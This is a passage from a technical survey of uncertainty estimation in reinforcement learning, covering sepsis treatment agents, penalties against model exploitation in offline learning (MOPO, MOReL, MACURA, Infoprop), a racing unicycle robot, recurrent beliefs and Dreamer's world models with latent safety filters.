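Choosing actions by sampling from the estimate of chance is a weak baseline, because a noisy action can get the highest sampled value even when the agent has nothing left to learn about it. The unfamiliar environments in the detection test were also easy to recognise, because their states were pure random noise. An agent would need an accurate estimate of chance to avoid risk, but none of the criteria measures whether the estimate matches the actual amount of randomness.

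### Treating sepsis

In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021), Festor, Luise and colleagues applied Clements and colleagues' method to sepsis in intensive care. Their agent learned from hospital records in MIMIC-III to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. It sorted patients into 752 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The researchers suggest that doctors give little weight to a recommendation with high epistemic uncertainty, and watch a patient closely when uncertainty due to chance is high.

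The estimates were first checked in two grid worlds. In one, only 1 per cent of the agent's experience of leaving the central square was kept, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. In the other, wind could blow the agent off a cliff, and the estimate of chance was highest where wind most affected the return. With the hospital data, epistemic uncertainty was low in most of the frequently visited states and high only in rarely visited ones.

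This is a sensible check, but with 752 states and 25 actions a hospital could instead count the records for each combination. The study doesn't test whether the agent's recommendations are worse where its uncertainty is high, or whether doctors make better decisions when they see the estimates. Festor and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also addresses sepsis and combines return distributions with an ensemble trained on resampled data.

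### Disputes over the division

The sepsis agent treats all patients in the same state as identical, so any differences between them count as chance. If the state described each patient in more detail, some of those differences would count as ignorance instead. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which is less random to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. It concludes that the distinction between chance and ignorance is unambiguous only within a given model.

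*Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, argues that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even within one model. Suppose a doctor knows that a treatment harms either everyone or no one, and considers both equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty is measured by how much the possible models disagree, it is as high as possible. By other definitions, it shrinks as evidence rules out models, so with only two left it is close to zero. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty could therefore be very large or almost nothing, depending on the definition, even though a single patient's result would show which model is true.

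*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the entropy measure of disagreement and the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data, although both definitions are common. In the sepsis records, doctors may have chosen doses partly because of signs they did not write down. More records of the same kind might never separate the effect of the dose from the effect of those signs, but a randomised trial could.

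One reply is to keep the distinction but not treat it as exact. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for classifiers, uses it as a guide to intuition and calibrates both parts together. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead proposes starting from the decision that a prediction supports. For the two treatments, this means asking how far total harms could vary and whether a trial on 20 patients would change the choice. An engineer can also set Hoel and colleagues' limits by counting collisions and delays, without deciding what the two estimates measure. Those counts apply only to traffic like that in the test.

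## How does uncertainty keep an agent from exploiting gaps in its data?

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions are all worth 0, and the errors in the agent's estimates are independent and normally distributed. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 actions on which the agent has plenty of data, and 1 for the other ten, on which it has very little. Although every estimate is right on average, the highest one belongs to one of the ten poorly known actions about 99 per cent of the time, and that highest estimate is on average about 1.5 too high.

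When the estimates come from a learned dynamics model, researchers call this problem model exploitation. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that the agent finds behaviour that earns a high return under the model's inaccurate dynamics but less in the real environment. Searching through more plans can make this worse, because a wider search finds larger errors.

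The same thing happens to values learned from recorded data. A bootstrapped target includes the highest estimated value in the next state. That value may belong to an action that nobody took in the records. If it is 10 too high and the discount is 0.9, it can raise the estimate one step earlier by 9, and the one before that by 8.1. An agent that could act would try the action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

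*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports how much this matters on simulated running and hopping robots. On nine datasets from trained or partly trained controllers, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard value-based algorithm, averaged 0.4 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert. Copying the recorded actions averaged 31.9.

### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

Deisenroth and Rasmussen's PILCO (2011) was an early model-based method for this problem. Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process, whose predictions are less certain where data are scarce. PILCO uses this model to predict a Gaussian distribution over possible states at each step, then adjusts the policy to improve the expected result. It therefore judges a policy that leads to unfamiliar states by its average result over many possible outcomes, rather than by a single prediction that may be too optimistic.

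Gaussian processes learn quickly from small datasets, but they work best when the dynamics are smooth, and a robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Their computation also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes about 1,000 times the computation.

In 2016, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen introduced Deep PILCO, which replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that uses dropout. It passes a set of sample states, called particles, through the network. After each step, it replaces the particles with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching. This can distort the forecast. For example, if a robot is equally likely to pass a pillar one metre to the left or one metre to the right, the matched bell curve peaks in the middle, where the pillar is. Deep PILCO still learned to control a pole on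 a cart in 2,000 time steps. Gal and colleagues suggested that the smoothing may help by making the policy easier to optimise and by discouraging plans whose outcomes split into separate groups.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, dropped the bell curve over states and kept the particles. Their method, PETS, combines a probabilistic ensemble with trajectory sampling:

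1. Train five networks, each on a resampled copy of the transitions recorded so far. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. Propose a set of action sequences.
3. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the present state and assign each copy to one of the networks.
4. Move each copy forward by drawing its next state from its network's bell curve, and repeat to the end of the planning period.
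5. Score the sequence by the average total reward of the 20 copies.
6. Propose new sequences similar to the best ones, and score them in the same way for several rounds.
7. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again.

After each trial, the networks train again on the enlarged dataset.

In step 3, each copy can either keep its network for the whole rollout or get a new one at every step. The choice resembles the one between shared and fresh dropout masks in a recurrent network. Suppose one network multiplies a state of 1 by 0.9 at each step and another multiplies it by 1.1. After twenty steps, copies that keep their networks have a standard deviation of 3.3. If they switch at random, the errors largely cancel and the standard deviation is 0.47. Keeping the network also lets a planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because copies with the same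 network differ only through chance.

PETS protects the agent only by averaging its networks' predictions, without penalising disagreement between them. Suppose one network wrongly predicts a reward of 100 for some plan and the other four correctly predict 0. The average is 20, so the planner instead chooses a plan for which all five networks predict 30. If the mistaken prediction were 200, the average would be 40 and the planner would choose the bad plan.

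### What PETS achieved

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as SAC and 1/125 as much as proximal policy optimization (PPO), another model-free algorithm. It matched PPO's final performance on all four test tasks in fewer than 100 trials. Earlier model-based methods with neural networks had learned quickly but usually ended up with worse policies than model-free methods. A Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS on the pole and cart but was too slow to run on the larger tasks.

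Chua and colleagues also compared the components of their method. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best, followed by single probabilistic networks, then ensembles without variances, and finally a single network with no uncertainty. How the method propagated uncertainty mattered much less than the type of model, although moment matching was unreliable on the half-cheetah. The learning curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so they never fall, even when the agent gets worse.

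The researchers warn that a probabilistic network's variance can take arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, which can disrupt planning. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) later combined trajectory sampling with dropout and used Deep PILCO and PETS as baselines.

### A penalty for uncertain steps

PETS can correct a mistaken model by collecting more data. With a fixed dataset, averaging may not be enough, so Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

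$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures uncertainty about the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then learns in the model with this reduced reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot's records contain a ten-step route with a total reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.05 at each step. The model also predicts a three-step shortcut, absent from the records, with a total reward of 16 and an uncertainty of 1 at each step. Without discounting, the penalised returns are:

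| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Recorded route | Shortcut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 9.5 | 13.0 | shortcut |
| 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | either |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | recorded route |

We can't tell from the records which weight is right. With a weight of 5, the robot misses the shortcut if it is open, and with a weight of 1, it runs into the door if the shortcut is locked.

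The penalty has a theoretical justification. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its return in the model. If one replaces the model's steps with real steps one at a time and adds up the changes, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The average is over rollouts in the model. $G$ is the expected true value of the next state the model predicts, minus the expected true value of the real next state. If $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma|G|$ everywhere, the penalised return can't exceed the true return. A policy that scores well under the penalty must then do at least as well in reality.

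It follows that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total uncertainty along the policy's rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty then takes away the same amount again. Suppose the policy that produced the data has a return of 50 and $\lambda\epsilon_u=2$, while a better policy has a return of 60 but $\lambda\epsilon_u=10$. The guarantees are 46 and 40, so the agent is sure of at least 46. It can hardly do worse than the people or programs that produced the records, provided that $u$ never understates the model's error.

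In practice, nobody has such a $u$, and the weight $\lambda$ that the theory requires penalizes even small errors heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. If a model assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong next state, its estimate of the next state's value can be off by 1. The theory then requires a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$ instead.

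Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods of this kind as typically based on ensemble disagreement, but MOPO's penalty does not measure disagreement. If five networks predicted five different next states, all with small variances, the penalty would be small. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee but say that it was accurate enough to work well.

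### How much the penalty changes the result

MOPO takes its training procedure from an earlier algorithm, MBPO, in which a model generates short rollouts from recorded states and SAC learns from them, so comparing the two shows roughly what the penalty adds. The table gives their average scores over three simulated robots for each kind of dataset. It also includes copying and BRAC-v, a method without a dynamics model that penalises a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

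| Source of the data | Copying | BRAC-v | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| One partly trained policy | 23.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Everything seen during training | 20.5 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 51.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. It did best where the data were varied. With data from one partly trained policy, BRAC-v did much better than MOPO, and Yu and colleagues suspect that such data contain too few different actions for the model to generalise. MOPO lost to MBPO only on a hopping robot with partly expert data, where MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO, with its penalty, scored 23.7. Copying the actions in the data scored 111.9. Results also varied widely between training runs. One of MOPO's averages, 63.3, had a standard deviation of 38.0.

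The researchers then tested whether an agent could go beyond its data. From records of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, the agent had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MBPO had an average return of 13.6 and MOPO 2,531, a little above the 2,312 of the best recorded run. The penalty therefore greatly improved the model-based method, but gave it only a small lead over BRAC-v, which uses no model and reached 2,333. When the task was to make a running half-cheetah jump, MOPO reached 4,017, MBPO 2,971 and the best method without a model 1,070.

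Penalising uncertainty differs from penalising distance from the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the usual penalties were good at detecting errors in the model's dynamics but less good at detecting states far from the dataset. It also notes that a model can generalise, so its error doesn't necessarily grow with distance. This favours penalising uncertainty rather than distance, since a robot may safely use an unrecorded movement that the model predicts correctly. However, a low penalty doesn't show that the agent is near the data.

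These comparisons used simulators, where a researcher can test a policy and then adjust $\lambda$. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from its records would have to test the policy on patients to adjust $\lambda$ this way.

### Halting, and pessimistic values

Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL, also from 2020, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. As Radic Webster and Flach describe it, if the largest discrepancy between ensemble members shows that a state and action are out-of-distribution, the model moves the agent to a final state with a heavy penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, the warehouse robot would take the shortcut only if the predicted reward came before the final state and outweighed the penalty. Yu and colleagues argue for the gradual penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky steps before returning to familiar states. The threshold's advantage is that a predicted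 reward beyond the boundary can't offset the penalty, however large it is.

An agent without a dynamics model can apply pessimism directly to its value estimates. It trains $N$ value networks and uses their lowest estimate in each bootstrapped target. For a recorded action, the estimates are similar, so the minimum is close to the average. For an unrecorded action, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average with ten networks and 2.5 with 100. In the example of the 1,000 worthless actions, an agent that takes the minimum of ten independent estimates for each action picks a poorly known one about 1 per cent of the time, instead of 99 per cent.

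Value networks trained on the same records rarely make independent errors, so a plain ensemble may have to be very large. EDAC, which An and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the networks more diverse by adding a term to the training objective. The term penalizes the networks when a small change in the action shifts their estimates in the same direction. Their estimates then diverge faster as actions move away from the recorded ones, so a smaller ensemble gives the same pessimism.

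### Stopping a rollout in time

If an agent can still collect data, penalising uncertainty in its rewards may keep it away from the states it needs to learn about. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) leave the reward unchanged and restrict the model instead. Their algorithm, MACURA, generates rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does, but ends each one when the networks disagree too much. The agent can still enter unfamiliar states in the real environment and collect data about them.

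Their analysis shows why both accuracy and length matter. If $\Delta$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities within the region where the agent uses it, and no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the true return of a rollout is at most

$$C=2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta$$

below the return in the model. With a largest reward of 1, an error of 0.01 and no discounting, $C$ is 1.1 for ten steps and 101 for 100 steps. MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a schedule fixed in advance, as if the model improved everywhere at the same rate. MACURA allows longer rollouts only where the networks agree, up to a limit of ten steps.

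It compares the networks in pairs, using the distance between their predicted bell curves. For two curves with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $d$ apart, the distance is

$$\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

The same difference between means therefore gives a larger distance when the networks predict less noise. If the means differ by 1, the distance is 0.125 when $\sigma=1$ and 12.5 when $\sigma=0.1$.

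MACURA sets the threshold by measuring disagreement after the first step of many rollouts that start from real recorded states. It takes the 95th percentile of these measurements, averages it over the rounds of training so far and multiplies the result by a constant. The threshold usually falls as the model improves. On a simulated humanoid, fixed thresholds of 150 and 300 each made learning unstable, at different stages of training.

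The constant needs tuning for each task, because the agent exploits the model's errors if it is too large and can learn slowly if it is too small. Frauenknecht and colleagues were more surprised that a very small constant also made training unstable. They suspect that the value networks overfit to the narrow range of imagined experience that strict limits allow.

On most of the simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and reached better final results, and it often did better than SAC too. Part of this advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random variation to its actions in the real environment and MBPO did not. Without that variation, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

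### Removing ignorance from the rollout

Stopping a rollout limits how far model errors accumulate, but the steps before the stop still contain errors. Trajectory sampling includes the spread between networks in each sampled state, as if it were randomness in the environment. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduces Infoprop, which removes this spread from the samples and uses it to decide when to stop.

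Consider a state with one dimension. The method first combines the networks' predictions into one bell curve with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$, giving more weight to networks with small variances. This is its estimate of what the environment does. The variance of the networks' means around $\bar\mu$ is $\delta^2$, the part due to ignorance. The method then draws a state $\hat s$ from one network, as in trajectory sampling, and corrects it:

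$$\tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2,\qquad K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2}$$

The next state in the rollout comes from a bell curve with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$.

Suppose two networks predict means of 4 and 6, each with a variance of 1. Then $\bar\mu=5$, $\bar\sigma^2=1$, $\delta^2=1$ and $K=0.5$. If the drawn state is 7, half of its distance from 5 counts as network error, so the corrected mean is 6 and the variance is 0.5. Over many draws, the corrected states have a variance of 1, equal to the estimated noise variance, while the uncorrected draws have a variance of 2. If the state is the sum of 20 such steps and each copy gets a new network at every step, trajectory sampling gives a variance of 40, of which the estimated noise accounts for only 20.

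The variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ also shows how precisely a sample from the model identifies the environment's state. When the networks agree exactly, $K=1$ and $\tilde\sigma^2=0$, so the sample corresponds to one state, whereas it could correspond to several when they disagree. Infoprop measures this ambiguity as entropy, in bits, and sums it along the rollout. With states rounded to the nearest 0.1, the step in the example adds about 4.9 bits to the total.

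The algorithm ends a rollout when a single step loses more information than 99 per cent of one-step predictions from real recorded states, or when the total loss exceeds a budget. The budget is 100 times the loss of a very accurate prediction, one at the lowest percentile of loss. A rollout could continue for 100 steps if each lost this small amount, or for 25 if each lost four times as much. The algorithm applies both limits to each dimension of the state separately and stops as soon as one dimension exceeds either.

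On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, whereas MBPO's had spread widely after 11. The researchers illustrate this with one dimension of the robot's state. Across the benchmark tasks in their main comparison, the agent trained with Infoprop learned as well as MACURA or better. However, more accurate imagined data did not by itself make training stable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the likely causes of the instability are overfitted value networks and a loss of plasticity, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found in exploring agents.

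Infoprop assumes that the networks' combined mean is nearly right within the trusted region and that the networks don't underestimate the noise. If both networks in the example had predicted 4 when the true value was 6, $\delta^2$ would be zero, so the method would record no loss and continue the rollout.

### Eleven minutes on a real robot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that must balance while driving. The robot learned to race around a fixed track without a physics simulator. Its policy received the robot's estimated state and the positions of the next 30 points on the track, and set the motor torques directly. The reward favoured speed and penalised straying from the centre line or crashing.

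The robot doesn't measure its full state, so the dynamics model received a short history of state estimates and motor commands. Someone first drove the robot around the track for one minute with a joystick and an existing controller. The robot then drove with its current policy and sent the data to a computing cluster. The cluster retrained the model, generated rollouts in parallel, improved the policy and sent it back. The robot learned to turn corners within five minutes of real experience, completed its first lap after six and reached its best performance after 11.

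| | Existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy also completed more than three times as many laps and stayed closer to the centre line. It took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which is hard to reproduce in a physics-based simulator.

In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues accurately say that this substantially outperformed a model predictive controller, but the controller was not built for racing. According to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), it is a network that imitates a model predictive controller and follows heading and speed commands. In the race, a person gave those commands by joystick. Subhasish and colleagues say that nobody had designed a controller for this task before. They report only one training run and did not repeat it with ordinary trajectory sampling.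 The experiment shows that the method can work on a fast, unstable machine, but not how much its treatment of uncertainty contributed.

The robot collected new data as it drove, so it could correct the model's mistakes. Learning entirely from recorded data is harder to use on real robots, because the first real test comes after training. The overview lists a 2025 paper by Li, Krause and Hutter on offline model-based learning for real robots among the methods that penalise, discard or give less weight to uncertain predictions. It also describes safety filters that use Infoprop's rollouts to reject dangerous actions during learning. All of Infoprop's results so far are for robots whose position and motion are fed directly to the model. Models that use camera images usually predict in a learned internal representation, often a recurrent one, and the overview describes uncertainty estimation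 in such representations as underexplored.

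## What happens when uncertainty is carried in a recurrent memory?

A robot with a camera sees only part of its situation, so it needs a probability distribution over what it can't see. This distribution is called a belief, and the robot updates it after every observation. The hidden state of a recurrent network is a list of numbers, and sometimes a few numbers are enough to determine a belief exactly.

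### Counting wins and losses

A two-armed bandit is a game with two slot machines, or arms, each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out. If all probabilities are equally likely at the start, then after $w$ wins and $l$ losses on one arm, the belief about that arm is a Beta$(w+1,\,l+1)$ distribution with a mean of $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. For example, three wins and one loss, in any order, give a mean of 0.67. Because the belief depends only on the number of wins and losses, two counts for each arm can replace the whole history.

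The counts also determine when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a player knows that one arm pays 60 per cent of the time and has never tried the other, which the player estimates pays 50 per cent of the time. With three pulls left, the player should stay with the known arm, but with four left, the player should try the other arm first, because a win would raise its estimate to 67 per cent and leave enough pulls to benefit from it.

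A recurrent network can learn to act on accumulated evidence without being told to count it. RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent policy on many tasks from one family. The policy receives its last action and reward at each step and keeps its hidden state for as long as the task lasts. Tracking evidence about the current task brings more reward, so training reinforces it. VariBAD, from Zintgraf and colleagues (2019), trains a recurrent network to output an explicit distribution over possible tasks, which the policy takes as an input.

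In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested how close the learned belief comes to the exact one. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long and with a known optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

The researchers then trained a second network to translate the LSTM's memory into the optimal agent's statistics, such as the counts. Actions and predictions computed from the translated memory closely matched the LSTM's own. Translating the statistics into the LSTM's memory was less accurate. For a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but an LSTM may store them differently because its training doesn't reward discarding the order.

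Recovering the counts from a network's memory is weak evidence that the network uses them, and the agreement in behaviour is stronger evidence. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often recover the counts about as well before training as after it, probably because an untrained recurrent network already ends up in a different state after almost every history.

### A belief about the wrong family

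The learned belief covers only possibilities that occurred in training. Suppose that in every training bandit, one arm won 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. An optimal agent for this family multiplies the odds that the first arm is the better one by 9 after each win on it and divides them by 9 after each loss. Now suppose that in a new bandit, the first arm wins 60 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. After six wins and four losses on the first arm, the agent's odds that this arm is better are 81 to 1, so it keeps pulling it and averages 0.3 fewer wins per pull than it would on the second arm. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the odds are about $10^{19}$ to 1. Sixty wins in 100 pulls would be almost impossible in any training bandit, but the agent does not detect this because it only compares the two training possibilities with each other.

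According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents that carry uncertainty in a recurrent memory generally act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents respond differently when they lack knowledge, and tests these changes in basic decision experiments.

### The memory in Dreamer

For a robot with a camera, nobody can write down the right statistics in advance. Dreamer, a series of agents from Hafner and colleagues, learns them as part of a world model, which is a dynamics model that predicts in a learned internal representation. The memory is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) with a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

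$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(z\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(z\mid h_t,o_t)$$

The deterministic part carries information from step to step, usually through a GRU. The model uses this part to compute the prior $p$, a distribution over the random part before the next observation $o_t$ arrives. The posterior $q$ also uses $o_t$. The model is trained to reconstruct the observation and the reward from its internal state. Training also penalises the divergence between posterior and prior, so that the prior learns to anticipate the next camera image.

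Once trained, the model can run without camera images by drawing each $\hat z_t$ from the prior and feeding it back in. Dreamer trains its policy and value function on these imagined rollouts. As in other stochastic recurrent models, the random draws represent chance and hidden information, not uncertainty about the weights.

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the RSSM also learns to treat the world as more random than it is, because its method of inference can't revise a belief about an earlier step. In their example, someone says that a box contains a hamster, you believe it, and then a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied. But if the RSSM was 95 per cent sure of the hamster, it has to explain most of the evidence as a hamster turning into a cat.

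Becker and Neumann confirmed this on a small linear system with known noise. Training that could revise earlier beliefs recovered the true noise level, while training with the RSSM's assumption substantially overestimated it. Yet this error seems to help, and they suggest that the extra randomness keeps the agent from relying too closely on an imperfect model, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty does in other methods. When they corrected the inference without adding such an estimate, agents did worse. Their own model uses exact updates to handle randomness in the environment and Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It matched the RSSM on standard, almost deterministic tasks and did better when the camera view was blocked or observations were missing.

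### Adding disagreement to imagination

The usual way to measure ignorance in an RSSM is to train a separate ensemble on its internal states. Each member predicts the next internal state from the current state and action. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) rewards the agent for disagreement among these predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that the agent can explore this way before it has a task, then adapt quickly when given one. Because the agent computes the reward on imagined trajectories, it can plan a route to an unfamiliar place without first reaching it by chance.

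Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use disagreement to avoid unfamiliar places. Their safety filter checks each action that a person or policy proposes and replaces it if it seems likely to end in failure. The filter learns a safety value from imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps. Leaving out discounting, this value is

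$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where the margin $\ell(z)$ is negative in a failure and $z'$ is the next imagined state. A sequence with margins of 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9 has a value of −0.2. An ordinary return would add them up to 1.8 and hide the failure.

An experiment with a simulated car shows why the margin isn't enough. The car had to avoid two regions, but the training data had no examples of it entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it placed the car in a safe position elsewhere. The predicted state looked ordinary, so the forecast didn't show the danger.

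Seo and colleagues therefore treat an unfamiliar transition as a failure too. They replace the margin with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\kappa(\epsilon-u)$, where $u$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the transition, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Their measure of disagreement, like MACURA's, accounts for predicted noise.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction. For a robot arm playing Jenga, they took the 90th percentile of disagreement in each of 30 calibration runs and used the 28th smallest of these values as the threshold. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of its steps will fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will notice an unfamiliar one.

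### How well the latent filter works

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
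| Known failures and disagreement between means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and noise-adjusted disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The noise-adjusted filter halved the failures, though one in five attempts still failed. Using only the difference between the networks' means gave slightly fewer failures but left over a quarter of attempts unfinished. Success rose only slightly compared with the filter trained on successful runs, which suggests that the main benefit is turning some failures into delays.

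The results with the real Jenga tower were clearer. The researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8 per cent of replays with the uncertainty-aware filter and in 82 per cent with a filter for known failures only, even though they had set the second filter to intervene earlier. The replayed actions were fixed, however, whereas a person might respond to the filter by changing course or trying the same move again.

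The uncertainty-aware filter's advantage depends on gaps in the training data. In a version of the car task with no examples of unsafe driving, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 0.50, no better than chance, while the uncertainty-aware filter's was 0.84. With 500 random drives added to the training data, both reached 0.97.

### When disagreement falls and error grows

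These methods depend on disagreement staying informative as the imagined rollout gets longer. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams*. They trained Dreamer agents from camera images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. They used two versions of the RSSM, one with a Gaussian random part and one with a categorical one, and trained an ensemble of five next-state predictors for each.

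They collected 50-step rollouts from each trained agent and picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They then ran twenty new rollouts from each of these states. In ten of them, the posterior corrected the internal state with a camera image before every prediction. In the other ten, the model ran on its prior alone, as in Dreamer's own training. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to read body positions from the internal state and compared these with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

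| Rollout | Start | Disagreement | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|---|
| With camera images | familiar | not compared | stays low |
| With camera images | unfamiliar | not compared | starts high, then falls |
| Imagined | familiar | stays low | grows |
| Imagined | unfamiliar | starts high, soon falls to the familiar level | grows |

Disagreement flagged an unfamiliar start, but only briefly. After that, it was about the same for an imagined rollout that had gone badly wrong as for one that was still accurate. The decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, since it gave accurate positions when the model had camera images.

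The model's reward predictions were also systematically too high in imagination, including from ordinary starting points. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing the predicted reward at each step with the reward from the same actions in the simulator. The predictions were accurate when the model received camera images.

### The attractor explanation

Berger and colleagues explain both results by an attractor, a region towards which the model's predictions tend to move. Suppose that a robot's state is a single number, with normal running at 0 and lying on the ground at 4. In reality, a fallen robot stays at 4, but the model has hardly any data on falls, and each of its predictions halves the distance to 0. After five steps, the model predicts a state of 0.125, which is close to normal running, and it also predicts the reward for running. If disagreement is proportional to the distance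 from familiar states, it has dropped by 97 per cent, while the error has grown from 0 to 3.875.

At each later step, the ensemble may correctly indicate that the model can predict what happens next to a running robot. But disagreement about the next step doesn't indicate whether the robot should be running in the first place.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly visual. Berger and colleagues compressed the internal states to two dimensions and drew arrows for the model's typical movements. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of arrows. A comparison model that predicted states that were measured directly became unstable, and its disagreement stayed high. They call these pictures observations rather than definitive findings. The pictures come from the best training run for each task, and the comparison model ran in a different simulation of a cheetah.

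Other causes could contribute. States picked for extreme disagreement will tend to show less of it a step later even without an attractor. Many of the unfamiliar states also came from rollouts with fixed actions that no longer suited the situation, whereas the new rollouts let the policy choose suitable ones. Some of the error may be random variation, which ensemble disagreement isn't meant to measure. The rollouts drew their states at random, and Becker and Neumann found that RSSMs exaggerate randomness. Ordinary model exploitation can also produce high imagined rewards.

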